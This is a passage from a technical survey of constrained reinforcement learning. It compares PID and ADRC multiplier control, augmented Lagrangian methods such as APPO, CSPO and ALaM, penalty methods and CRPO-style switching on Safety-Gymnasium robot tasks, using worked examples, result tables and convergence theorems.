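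On Doggo's harder goal task, with a cost limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and compared proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1. Proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. To score safety during training, they added up the amount by which cost exceeded the limit at each update. For a given total violation, runs with proportional control reached rewards that no setting of the standard method had reached. Proportional control also lowered the total on the other three tasks they tested, which used the Point, Car and Doggo robots, as long as K_I was below 0.1. The results for each setting are averages of four runs. An agent that stays exactly at the limit and one that stays far below it both score zero on this measure.

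A large integral gain without proportional control also removes the oscillations, but it lowers reward. This was the result on the button task with a limit of 200 at K_I = 0.1. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and reward remained high. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent can keep learning about reward at every update when the multiplier is steady, but not when it changes wildly.

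No one has yet explained why the swings disappear at high K_I. Baelde points out that the linear theory does not predict this, and conjectures that policy improvement disturbs cost only within a certain range of frequencies. Raising K_I would then speed up the multiplier's natural oscillation until its frequency left that range. If so, the swings should grow and then shrink as K_I rises, which a new sweep could check.

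Derivative control removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control on the Doggo button task. It also slowed the rise in cost towards the limit. In further runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the Point robot and from 50 to 100 for the Car. Cost still climbed to the new limit, but more gradually with the derivative term. They consider the slower rise useful where people monitor a system and may want time to intervene.

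### Choosing the gains

Three gains are harder to choose than one, as Belouadah and colleagues, who ran the PID method on nine tasks, also note. Ji and colleagues warn in their guidance for Safety-Gymnasium that too large a K_P makes the multiplier oscillate, too small a K_P makes it slow, and too large a K_D makes it oversensitive to noise. Zhang and colleagues varied K_D for PPO with the Car robot on the push task. With K_D at 1, 51% of training episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25. The rate was 67% at 0.01, and at 0.001 nearly all episodes exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 121. On the button task, the rate was close to 100% at every value of K_D.

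The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the correct λ is too, so the old gains are effectively ten times too small. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the reward gradient's length. On the Point robot's easier goal task, this made learning curves nearly identical across reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10.

Adding damping does not remove the source of a disturbance. Baelde studied a one-step task in which the cost of an action rises and falls in a regular cycle that the agent cannot see. The policy learned from a critic that averaged over many cycles, while the multiplier responded to recent measured costs. This mismatch can lock the multiplier into an oscillation at half the frequency of the cycle. At one setting, the standard method locked in 29 of 50 runs, and the method with a proportional term locked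 in only 2. Linear theory had predicted that, at the most dangerous frequency, the method with the proportional term would lock in at least 6 of 10 runs, but none did. Baelde attributes the difference to the projection, which cut off the oscillation whenever the multiplier reached zero. The agent with the proportional term still recovered only about a quarter of the lost reward at best. Average cost stayed within the limit even in the runs that locked.

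### A disturbance observer and a moving target

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed PID gains transfer poorly between tasks because cost responds to the penalty differently as the policy changes. Their alternative is active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC, which estimates the unpredictable part of the cost's behaviour and cancels it. It starts from a simple model:

J̈_C = f − λ

The multiplier pushes cost down, and the disturbance f stands for everything else, including the pull of the reward, changes in the policy and noise. An observer keeps a running estimate f̂, which follows

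rate of change of f̂ = ω_o (J̈_C + λ − f̂)

According to the model, the true disturbance f equals J̈_C + λ, so the estimate moves towards that value, and a larger gain ω_o makes it move faster. The implementation rearranges this update so that it needs only the first derivative of cost. The model is crude, because in the one-number example the multiplier directly changes the first derivative of cost, not the second, and f would have to account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues call the model a local abstraction.

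The second component is a reference path r(t), which replaces the fixed target. It starts at the current cost, with the current slope, and approaches d according to

r̈ = −2c_r ṙ − c_r²(r − d)

where c_r sets the speed. If cost starts at 60 with no slope, the limit is 25 and c_r is 0.1, the target is 51 after 10 units of time, 39 after 20 and 28 after 40. The controller thus tolerates some violation early on instead of reacting violently to it. An agent that starts at a cost of zero has a path that rises towards 25 from below, and the controller can penalise it for running ahead of the path while it is still within the limit.

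The multiplier combines the two components:

λ = k_ap (J_C − r) + k_ad (J̇_C − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈

If f̂ were exact, the gap e = J_C − r would obey ë + k_ad ė + k_ap e = 0. This is again the equation of a damped spring, but the designer now chooses the friction, k_ad.

With f̂ written out and a constant target, r = d, the rule becomes a PID controller with K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_I = ω_o k_ap and K_D = k_ad + ω_o. ADRC therefore adds to PID the reference path and a way of setting ω_o during training from the largest changes in recent cost measurements. The theory gives a lower bound that ω_o must exceed for stability, but its guarantees do not cover every PID controller. For example, matching the gains of the PID baseline in the experiments (K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01) requires a k_ad of about −0.08, and the theory assumes that k_ad is positive.

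Zhang and colleagues prove that cost in their model converges to d when ω_o is above the bound. The resting-point argument also implies this, because the rule still integrates J_C − r and r ends at d.

### What ADRC achieved during training

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with five random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

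| Task | Violation rate: standard | PID | ADRC | Average training cost: standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, button | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 84.1 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| Car, circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 33.5 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| Racecar, goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| Racecar, push | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 35.5 | 49.7 | 29.4 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all four tasks, while PID was worse than the standard method in two. The standard deviations are mostly close to 20 percentage points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. With ADRC, average training cost was still above the limit in three tasks. ADRC did not always help with other learning algorithms. With DDPG, which learns from stored experience, its violation rate on the racecar's button task was 85%, compared with 76% for the standard method.

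In an ablation on the racecar's goal task, full ADRC had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 79% for PID. Removing either the observer or the path raised ADRC's rate, to 54% in one case and 65% in the other, which supports using both. Two tables in the paper disagree on which removal produced which rate, so the ablation does not show which component matters more.

ADRC also has gains to tune. On the same task, raising k_ap from 0.1 to 1 doubled the violation rate to 70%, and raising c_r from 0.1 to 0.25 increased it to 63%. On the Car push task, c_r values of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 gave violation rates of 16%, 57% and 12%. A smooth effect of c_r is unlikely to produce that pattern, so much of the variation may be due to chance.

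### Why cost ended below the target

The costs of the trained policies are harder to reconcile with the theory. On the Swimmer velocity task, PPO with PID finished at an average cost of 22.4 and PPO with ADRC at 16.8, for nearly the same reward (30.1 and 29.4). On the Hopper task, their average costs were 48.2 and 8.2. ADRC therefore finished 8.2 below its target of 25 on Swimmer and 16.8 below it on Hopper. It ended closer to the limit on the Car circle task, where Zhang and colleagues ran one trained TRPO agent per method for 5,000 steps and counted 132 unsafe steps for ADRC, 320 for PID and 496 for the standard method. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps would allow 125, so ADRC was just above the limit.

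One possible explanation is that training ended during a dip in cost after an overshoot. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) trained image networks to use fewer weights, a problem whose optimum lies on the boundary. The standard update overshot into the permitted region, and adding a proportional term removed the overshoot, which reduced the slack in that case. The ADRC runs also steadily lowered the policy learning rate during training, so a policy might have nearly stopped changing before cost climbed back to 25. But PPO with ADRC on Swimmer averaged a cost of 18.3 over all of training and 16.8 at the end, which does not look like a slow climb towards the limit.

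The projection of I offers a more lasting cause. Each update changes I by Δ plus whatever the projection adds to keep I from going below zero. If I stays bounded over a long run, these changes must average out to zero, so

average J_C = d − average amount added by the projection

Noise therefore does not shift the average cost while the integral term I stays above zero. The average cost can remain below the limit only if I keeps hitting zero, which can happen at a local optimum, for example.

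Noise can also hold cost below the limit through the one-sided derivative. If cost is steady but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5.5, the difference between two successive estimates averages zero, but its positive part averages about 3.1. A derivative gain of 0.2 then adds an average penalty of 0.62 from noise alone. In the one-number example, the agent needs a penalty of only 0.55 to stay at the limit, so the integral would fall to zero, its minimum, and cost would remain at about 18. Smoothing the estimates weakens this effect but does not remove it.

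ADRC seems more exposed to the noise effect than PID, because its derivative gain includes ω_o, which noisy cost measurements can raise. The PID baseline had a derivative gain of only 0.01. This explanation fits the order of the final costs, but it is inferred from the update rule, and a local optimum could produce the same costs. The final values of I and λ would help to separate the two explanations, since I should be near zero in both cases but λ should be near zero only at a local optimum.

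This kind of slack is hard to rely on. Zhang and colleagues trained TRPO with ADRC on the Swimmer task with different levels of added noise. Final average costs were 18.4, 18.0, 4.2 and 18.2 at noise levels of 0, 2, 5 and 10. Between levels 0 and 2, average cost barely changed, but the violation rate rose from 12% to 28% and reward fell by about half.

They also describe creating slack deliberately by ending the reference path at d − ε instead of d. If ε is larger than their bound on the tracking error, cost in their model eventually stays within the limit permanently. This slack comes from the stricter target, and a standard multiplier with the same target would have the same equilibrium.

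## Augmented Lagrangians and quadratic penalties

A PID controller damps oscillations in cost by changing how the multiplier responds. An augmented Lagrangian has much the same effect, but it changes the objective that the policy maximises. It adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian, so the penalty on cost grows as soon as cost rises, before the multiplier has fully adjusted. The technique dates from the 1960s and is standard in constrained optimisation.

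### The augmented objective

As before, g stands for J_C − d. If cost had to equal the limit exactly, the method would subtract λg + (c/2)g² from the reward, where c > 0 is the penalty factor. A policy may also stay below the limit, so the standard derivation adds a variable s ≥ 0 for the unused budget and requires g + s = 0. The objective becomes

J − λ(g + s) − (c/2)(g + s)²

For any given policy, the best choice of s is (−g − λ/c)₊. Substituting it leaves the augmented Lagrangian for an inequality constraint:

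L_c(θ, λ) = J − (1/2c) [(λ + cg)₊² − λ²]

Its gradient in the policy parameters is

∇J − (λ + cg)₊ ∇J_C

This is the gradient of the ordinary Lagrangian with λ replaced by an effective multiplier, (λ + cg)₊. If λ is 0.3 and c is 0.01, the effective multiplier is 0.6 at a cost of 55 and 0.2 at a cost of 15. The effective multiplier changes as soon as the cost does, even if λ has not changed.

In the classical method, the policy first maximises L_c with λ held fixed, and then the multiplier takes over the effective value:

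λ ← (λ + cg)₊

In the one-number example, each round of this procedure divides the error in λ by 1 + 100c. Starting from λ = 0 with c = 0.01, cost after successive rounds is 52.5, 38.8, 31.9 and 28.4. With c = 0.1, it is 30, 25.5 and 25.04. Cost never oscillates, but it is above the limit in every round because λ starts too low. If λ starts too high, at 0.8, cost approaches the limit from below, and with c = 0.01 it is 12.5 and 18.8 after the first two rounds.

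Both sequences end at 25. At the resting point, the effective multiplier equals λ, so the conditions for that point are the same as in the standard method and do not include the penalty factor c.

### The same friction as a proportional term

Deep-learning methods rarely maximise the objective fully before each multiplier update. Suppose instead that the policy and λ both change gradually, with λ̇ = αg. The damped-spring equation then becomes

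ẍ + (A + cg∇²g + c∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The last part of the friction, c∇g∇gᵀ, is the same term that a proportional gain of K_P = c adds. The other new part, cg∇²g, depends on the curvature of cost, so it is zero in the one-number example, where cost is linear. Penalty factors of 0.01 and 0.1 therefore reproduce the earlier runs with proportional gains of the same values.

Above the limit, the extra term adds friction where cost curves upwards and removes it where cost curves downwards. Proportional control has the same curvature term, but its equations don't show it separately because they define λ to include K_P g, which puts the term inside A. With exact gradients and very small steps, the two methods follow the same path.

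In real training, PID control and an augmented objective behave differently. A PID controller computes one multiplier from each batch and holds it fixed while the policy takes many gradient steps. An augmented objective updates its estimate of g during those steps, so the penalty weakens as the estimated cost falls.

### When nothing else damps the updates

In the standard method, only the curvature of reward and cost damps oscillation, and some problems have no curvature. In a tabular problem, which has finitely many states and actions and a separate probability for each action in each state, reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. The Lagrangian is therefore linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed λ, and linear in λ for a fixed policy. This lack of curvature is a second cause of oscillation, separate from the noise and delays of deep learning.

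In a linear version of the example, reward is 5.5x, with x between 0 and 8, while the cost is still 10x and the limit 25. The optimum is still x = 2.5 with λ = 0.55. If the agent starts at x = 2 and λ = 0.55, with α = 0.01, cost moves between 20 and 30 forever while λ moves between 0.5 and 0.6. Updating x and λ simultaneously in finite steps makes these swings grow. Solving exactly for the best policy at each λ does not help either, because no λ makes 2.5 the only best x. The best x is 8 if λ is below 0.55 and 0 if it is above, and at 0.55 every x is equally good.

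The average cost over each cycle is exactly 25, which is why many convergence proofs for constrained problems apply to an average of the policies produced during training. To use that average, an agent must store all the policies and pick one at random for each episode. In the linear example, about half of the stored policies would exceed the limit, some by as much as 5.

Adding the quadratic penalty gives the linear example a friction of 100c. With c = 0.01, each full swing is about 3% as large as the one before. The classical method does even better, reaching the cost limit in two maximisations. With c = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the first gives a cost of 30.5 and raises λ to 0.55, and the second gives a cost of 25, which is the limit.

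### A guarantee for the last policy

In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this effect to guarantee convergence for the final policy. They rewrite the constrained problem as a linear programme over occupancy measures and add a variable for the unused budget. The augmented objective is then concave in the occupancy measure, so a standard analysis of the augmented Lagrangian applies. Each occupancy measure corresponds to one policy, so the result also holds for policies.

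Their first theorem assumes that in round t the solver finds a policy whose augmented objective is within a constant times 1/t² of the best value. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the final policy's reward is within about ε of the best permitted reward, and its cost exceeds the limit by at most about ε. The theorem holds for any positive penalty factor.

The solver is the difficult part. In the notation used here, the policy gradient of the augmented objective is that of an ordinary problem with the reward

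r − (λ + cg)₊ × cost

at each step. This reward changes whenever the policy changes, so the usual proofs, which rely on a fixed reward, do not apply. Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent. In each state, the update raises the probability of an action in proportion to its estimated long-term value and then adjusts the results so that they are valid probabilities again. The main assumption is that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, which removes the problem of exploration. They prove the boundedness and smoothness that the analysis also needs.

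Round t takes a number of gradient evaluations proportional to t², so the total is proportional to 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore requires up to 64 times as many evaluations. Some earlier tabular methods have much better rates, but their proofs do not extend to large problems. Lu and colleagues prove the same 1/ε⁶ rate for log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a fixed set of features. Their proof requires the error from using limited features to shrink roughly as ε¹⁶. This factor is 10⁻¹⁶ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees little for realistic features. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this strong dependence as a limitation.

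Their main tabular test was a cliff world, a small grid task with a constraint. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the augmented Lagrangian converged smoothly to the optimal reward and zero violation. Two earlier methods that add regularisation to the policy or the multiplier also converged without noticeable oscillation, so the quadratic penalty is not the only way to stop it. With log-linear policies built on 60 features, the augmented method again converged reliably. PPO with a standard multiplier did about as well, but without a guarantee.

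They also tested neural policies on three Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks, with five seeds and a limit of 25. One version used PPO and the other used softmax policy mirror ascent (SPMA), a newer policy-gradient method. The final costs were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPMA, augmented Lagrangian | 22.3 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| PPO, augmented Lagrangian | 27.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
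| PPO, standard multiplier | 20.0 | 17.3 | 18.4 |

Lu and colleagues report that the SPMA version stayed closest to the limit and oscillated least. The two PPO rows are a fairer test of the quadratic penalty. Their final costs do not differ consistently, and the augmented version earned slightly less reward in all three tasks. Part of SPMA's advantage may therefore come from the policy optimiser. The tuning also favoured runs near the limit, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings with the highest reward among those that met a slightly relaxed constraint.

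### APPO and the growing penalty factor

The augmented Lagrangian entered deep safe reinforcement learning mainly through APPO, which Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. APPO uses the augmented objective with PPO's clipping on both the reward and the cost, and sets λ ← (λ + cg)₊ after each policy update. They prove that for every c above some finite value, the augmented problem has the same optimal policies as the original one. So when the constraint is active, the optimal policy still has a cost of d.

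Near the optimum, they show that the violation is approximately

g ≈ (λ* − λ)/c

where λ* is the correct multiplier. In the one-number example the exact relation is g = (0.55 − λ)/(c + 0.01). A larger c thus makes cost less sensitive to errors in λ. APPO raises c during training whenever |max(g, −λ/c)| exceeds 1/c. If λ is above 1, a cost well below the limit can also trigger the increase, so the rule responds to distance from the limit on both sides.

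Dai and colleagues stress that the penalty starts before cost reaches the limit, from g = −λ/c upwards. With λ = 0.55 and c = 0.1, it starts at a cost of 19.5. That is earlier than a penalty that begins at the limit, but the standard Lagrangian would already apply the full multiplier of 0.55 at that cost, while APPO's effective multiplier is only 0.25 at a cost of 22. Below the limit, the quadratic term weakens the penalty and lets cost rise towards d, so the early start does not create a safety margin.

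The results fit this reading. Dai and colleagues compared APPO with seven other methods on eight tasks. In seven of them, APPO had the highest or joint-highest reward among the methods that met the limit. Its average cost was closer to the limit than the standard Lagrangian's in five tasks, further away in two and equally close in one. For the ant, with a limit of about 103, APPO's cost was 102 and the standard method's was 81. But many of the confidence intervals are wide. For example, APPO's cost for the Point robot on the goal task was 24.3 ± 19.7.

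### Scaling the penalty by the slope of cost

A fixed penalty factor has different effects in different places. Where cost changes steeply with the policy parameters, a moderate c can cause overshoot, and where cost is nearly flat, the same c may do very little. CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adjusts for the slope. To first order, the shortest step that brings cost back to the limit is

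Δθ = −g∇g / ‖∇g‖²

CSPO aims for a fraction a of this step, with a between 0 and 1. It adds the penalty (a/2)g₊²/‖∇g‖² to the Lagrangian, which gives an effective multiplier of

λ + a g₊ / ‖∇g‖²

The correction is zero at and below the limit. Above it, the extra friction is c∇g∇gᵀ with c = a/‖∇g‖². Its strength in the direction that changes cost is exactly a, however steep cost is. In the one-number example, ‖∇g‖² is 100. With α = 0.01 and a = 0.3, cost peaks at 51 and later dips to 23, compared with 55 and 20 for the standard method. With a = 0.85, it peaks at 46 and does not visibly dip. In each case, cost settles at 25.

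The correction can't replace the multiplier. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small policy step lowers cost whenever the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/a. Smaller violations may persist until λ grows. In the example, if λ stayed at zero, the correction with a = 0.85 would not stop the cost from rising until it reached 54.7.

They prove in Proposition 3.2 that the original and penalised problems have the same solutions to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, including complementary slackness. At any policy within the limit, g₊ is zero, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and the two sets of conditions are identical. CSPO therefore speeds up the return to the limit, but its resting point is still J_C = d when the constraint is active.

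### How quickly CSPO recovers

Belouadah and colleagues measure time to safety, the number of epochs from the start of a violation until average cost returns to the limit. They also measure reward preservation, which is reward after recovery divided by reward before. They ran each method with five seeds, for 500 epochs per run, with a cost limit of 25. The table compares recovery times and the number of epochs above the limit.

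| Task | Epochs to recover: standard | APPO | CSPO | Epochs above the limit: standard | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 7.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 112 | 116 | 66 |
| Point, button | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 83 | 145 | 104 |
| Car, goal | 7.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 141 | 135 | 117 |
| Car, button | 11.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 214 | 142 | 116 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 122 | 139 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 140 | 135 | 101 |
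| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 110 | 84 | 40 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 83 | 129 | 13 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

CSPO recovered faster than the standard method in every task, and faster than the PID method. APPO recovered fastest in the ant, humanoid and HalfCheetah tasks. CSPO's reward preservation was between 0.91 and 1.01, so it lost little reward while recovering.

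Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations, as APPO spent more epochs above the limit than the standard method in four of the nine tasks. This is expected of a method that holds cost near the limit, because noise keeps pushing the measured average across it. If each epoch's cost were independent and equally likely to be above or below the limit, the average violation would last only two epochs, yet half of all epochs would be violations. Short violations are therefore evidence that oscillations are damped, but not that the agent stays away from the limit.

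Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's advantage over APPO and the standard method to the scaling by slope. But CSPO and APPO also differ in other ways. APPO's penalty also acts below the limit, and its penalty factor was 0.2 throughout, while they set CSPO's a to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. Within CSPO's runs, recovery was slower where cost was steep, as intended. It took 6.2 epochs against 2.3 for the humanoid, and 5.3 against 3.6 for the ant.

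Some of CSPO's runs ended well below the limit, and the one-sided correction may contribute to this. As with the PID method's one-sided derivative, noise in the cost estimate adds to the average penalty and can hold cost below d. The effect is strongest where cost is nearly flat, because 1/‖∇g‖² is large there. Starting CSPO's multiplier at 0.1 also led to lower reward and a persistently underused budget. Neither effect lets a designer control the size of the margin.

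### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier limits average cost, but some problems require safety from every starting state. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and when states are continuous, a neural network has to output them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that ordinary gradient updates are especially unstable for such a network. An update meant for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states, so an overshoot near a hazard can also distort the multipliers in safe areas.

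The proposed method, ALaM, applies the augmented Lagrangian state by state. Let F(x) be the expected discounted cost from state x onwards, which must be at most zero. The multiplier's target is

max(λ(x) + cF(x), 0)

and the network learns to predict this target by ordinary regression. The penalty factor grows by 1% whenever the average deviation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.

Under the convergence theorem, the multipliers approach an optimal set and any limit of the policies is optimal. The theorem assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that reward is concave and F is convex in the policy. Neural policies do not generally meet these conditions. According to the paper, the usual way of obtaining convexity, through occupancy measures, is hard to extend to a separate constraint at every state.

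The experiments combined ALaM with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A multiplier network trained by ordinary gradient ascent fluctuated severely, while ALaM's training was much steadier and had fewer violations. Versions of APPO and the PID method built on soft actor-critic only partly reduced the oscillations, often with lower reward. When the researchers kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but replaced the regression with gradient ascent, the oscillations grew again, so the penalty alone was not enough to stabilise a multiplier network.

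ALaM's resting point satisfies the same condition as the others, λ(x)F(x) = 0, in every state. But its limit is F(x) = 0, which means no future violations because costs cannot be negative. The experiments relaxed this to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overcautious policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost that just meets this limit would total about 1 per 1,000-step episode, compared with the usual limit of 25. ALaM's low costs come mainly from this much stricter limit.

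### Penalties without a multiplier

If the multiplier is removed from these methods and only a quadratic penalty remains, cost settles above the limit, as it does under proportional control with no integral term. The agent then maximises J − (c/2)g₊². The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so the agent still gains by going slightly over if that increases reward. In the one-number example, even c = 1 leaves cost at 25.5. The excess disappears only as c grows without bound, and a large c also amplifies errors in the cost estimate.

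A penalty proportional to the excess avoids this problem. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced P3O, which in effect maximises J − κg₊ with a fixed κ. As Belouadah and colleagues explain, this objective has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. In the example, any κ above 0.55 gives a resting point of exactly 25. The designer no longer has to find the exact multiplier, but still has to choose a κ above it without knowing its value.

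Setting κ very high as a precaution can make the cost oscillate, because the gradient jumps at the limit. With κ = 20 and a policy step size of 0.01, the cost in the example rises gradually, crosses the limit, and drops to about 6 before climbing again. The average cost is well below 25, but only because the steps are too large for the cost to settle at the limit. Smaller steps would bring the average back towards the limit, and in real training PPO's clipping restrains jumps of this size. A logarithmic barrier, by contrast, penalises cost before it reaches the limit, so the agent settles below the limit even with exact updates.

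## Switching between reward steps and cost steps

Feedback controllers and augmented Lagrangians keep a multiplier and make the penalty respond sooner. In *CRPO* (2021), Xu, Liang and Lan removed the multiplier. Each update of their algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimization, optimizes either reward or cost, depending on the latest cost estimate. CRPO is still a common baseline. In *OmniPiano* (2026), for example, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested it and three other safe algorithms on piano playing with simulated robot hands.

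### The switching rule

At each update, CRPO estimates the current policy's expected cost J_C and compares it with d + η, where η is a small positive tolerance, not a step size.

- If the estimate is at most d + η, CRPO adds the policy to a list of policies that passed and takes one step to raise reward.
- If the estimate is higher, CRPO takes one step to lower cost and ignores reward.

At the end of training, it returns a policy drawn at random from the list. The steps can come from any policy optimiser, such as TRPO or PPO.

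CRPO's tolerance η puts the threshold for switching to cost steps above the limit d. With d = 25 and η = 0.5, a policy with a cost of 25.4 still gets a reward step. Xu, Liang and Lan consider the immediate switch CRPO's main advantage, because there is no multiplier that must fall once cost is back within the limit.

### Chatter around the threshold

In the one-number example, let a reward step add 0.01 × (8 − x) to x and a cost step subtract 0.01 × 10, so both use a step size of 0.01. With η = 0.5, the threshold is a cost of 25.5. Starting from x = 0, the agent takes 39 reward steps to pass the threshold, reaching a cost of 25.9. The cost then stays between 24.5 and 26.0. The standard Lagrangian method overshot to 55 from the same start, so removing the multiplier's memory removes the large swings.

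The agent still moves to the threshold, because every policy below the threshold gets a reward step. The updates soon repeat in a cycle of 31, with 20 reward steps and 11 cost steps, so about 35% of steps reduce cost. Near the limit, the reward gradient is 5.5 and the cost gradient is 10, so the two kinds of step cancel out over each cycle (20 × 5.5 = 11 × 10). The ratio of cost steps to reward steps, 11/20 = 0.55, is exactly the correct multiplier. CRPO thus replaces the weight on cost with the share of updates that reduce cost, and its switching rule produces that share without any learning.

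The share of cost steps depends on the step sizes. If cost steps were twice as large, they would need to make up only about 22% of updates. But whatever the step sizes, a cost step is taken only when the estimated cost is above the threshold, d + η. An agent held at the threshold by switching therefore keeps violating it, at a rate of 35% in the example. Smaller steps make these violations smaller but not less frequent. Half of the policies that pass this threshold also exceed the true limit of 25, by up to 0.5.

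Fixing the share in advance would bring back the problem of choosing a fixed penalty. In the example, devoting a third of updates to cost is equivalent to λ = 0.5 and gives a cost of 30, while devoting 40% gives a cost of 13. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) examines CHPO, an algorithm that devotes a set fraction of its updates to cost. On two tasks, average costs under some CHPO settings still oscillated around the limit late in training.

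### What the theorems guarantee

Xu, Liang and Lan prove their first guarantee for tabular problems. Each step follows the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. Let n be the number of state-action pairs and T the number of updates. With high probability, both the reward gap and the violation of the returned policy, averaged over the random draw, are at most a constant times

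√n / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

The theorem sets the tolerance η in proportion to this same quantity and the step size in proportion to (1 − γ)^1.5 / √(nT). It also requires accurate value estimates, which take roughly T evaluation steps per update. The starting policy can be any policy, including one that violates the limit. Halving the error takes four times as many updates and about sixteen times as many evaluation steps in total.

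The bound on violation follows almost directly from the rule. Every policy on the list had an estimated cost of at most d + η, so its true cost exceeds d by at most η plus the estimation error. The bound shrinks as 1/√T because η does.

The bound on reward needs a positive tolerance η, because without it a cost step might not be guaranteed to bring the current policy closer to π*, the best permitted policy. The proof tracks the distance between these two policies, measured by how much their action probabilities differ. Whenever CRPO takes a cost step, the current policy's cost exceeds that of π* by at least η, up to estimation error, so the step shrinks this distance by an amount proportional to η, apart from a small error. A reward step shrinks it in proportion to the reward gap between the two policies. The distance can't fall below zero, so CRPO can't keep taking cost steps, or reward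 steps with a large gap, indefinitely. Therefore, either at least half of the policies pass the cost check and have a small average gap, or the policies that pass earn at least as much reward as π* on average.

The guarantee covers a policy chosen at random from the list, whereas Lu and colleagues' result for the augmented Lagrangian covers the last policy. In the example, a run that returned its last policy would have a 35% chance of returning one that had failed the test.

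The second guarantee covers policies computed by a two-layer neural network. The violation again shrinks as 1/√T, but an additional error shrinks only as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width. Halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. The proof also assumes that very wide networks of this kind can represent the true value functions, and that the noise rarely takes extreme values.

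In this setting, the best violation bound that Xu, Liang and Lan cite for a primal-dual method (one that learns a multiplier alongside the policy) shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T updates, compared with 1/√T for the switching method. After 10,000 updates, T^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√T is 0.01. The two methods' reward bounds shrink at the same rate. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so a weaker bound does not prove that the primal-dual method violates the cost limit more.

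### Tracking the limit in Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu, Liang and Lan tested CRPO on two small control tasks with two cost limits each. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. It incurs a cost for each step with the cart in one of five narrow stretches of track, and for each step with the pole leaning more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm and incurs a cost for applying torque while a link swings in a prohibited direction. They used TRPO with ten random seeds and η = 0.5. They chose the best multiplier step size for the primal-dual baseline on each task.

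In both tasks, CRPO's costs followed the limits "almost exactly". The baseline also satisfied the limits eventually, but before then it tended to enforce them too strongly or too weakly, and it earned less reward. Xu, Liang and Lan consider the close tracking a strength, because an agent that fully explores the boundary can find the best permitted policy. But it also means that CRPO provides no margin below the limits.

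They also varied η from 0.5 to 10 in Acrobot and got almost identical learning curves, which they describe as robustness. In the one-number example, the same change would raise cost by about 10. An Acrobot episode lasts 500 steps, and each step can incur a cost of 1, so an increase of 10 may be small compared with typical costs there. The result doesn't show that η is harmless in a task with a limit of 25.

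### PCRPO and ESPO

When cost is close to the threshold, CRPO can alternate between reward steps and cost steps that partly undo each other. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) proposed a softer rule, PCRPO, in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. PCRPO replaces the single threshold with a band around the limit. The agent takes cost steps when cost is above the band and reward steps when cost is below it. Inside the band, it works on both.

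Let u be the reward gradient and v the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, the agent follows their average. If it is larger, the agent first removes from each the part that opposes the other:

u⁺ = u − (u·v/‖v‖²) v

v⁺ = v − (u·v/‖u‖²) u

It then follows the average of u⁺ and v⁺. To first order, u⁺ raises reward without changing cost, and v⁺ lowers cost without changing reward, so their average improves both.

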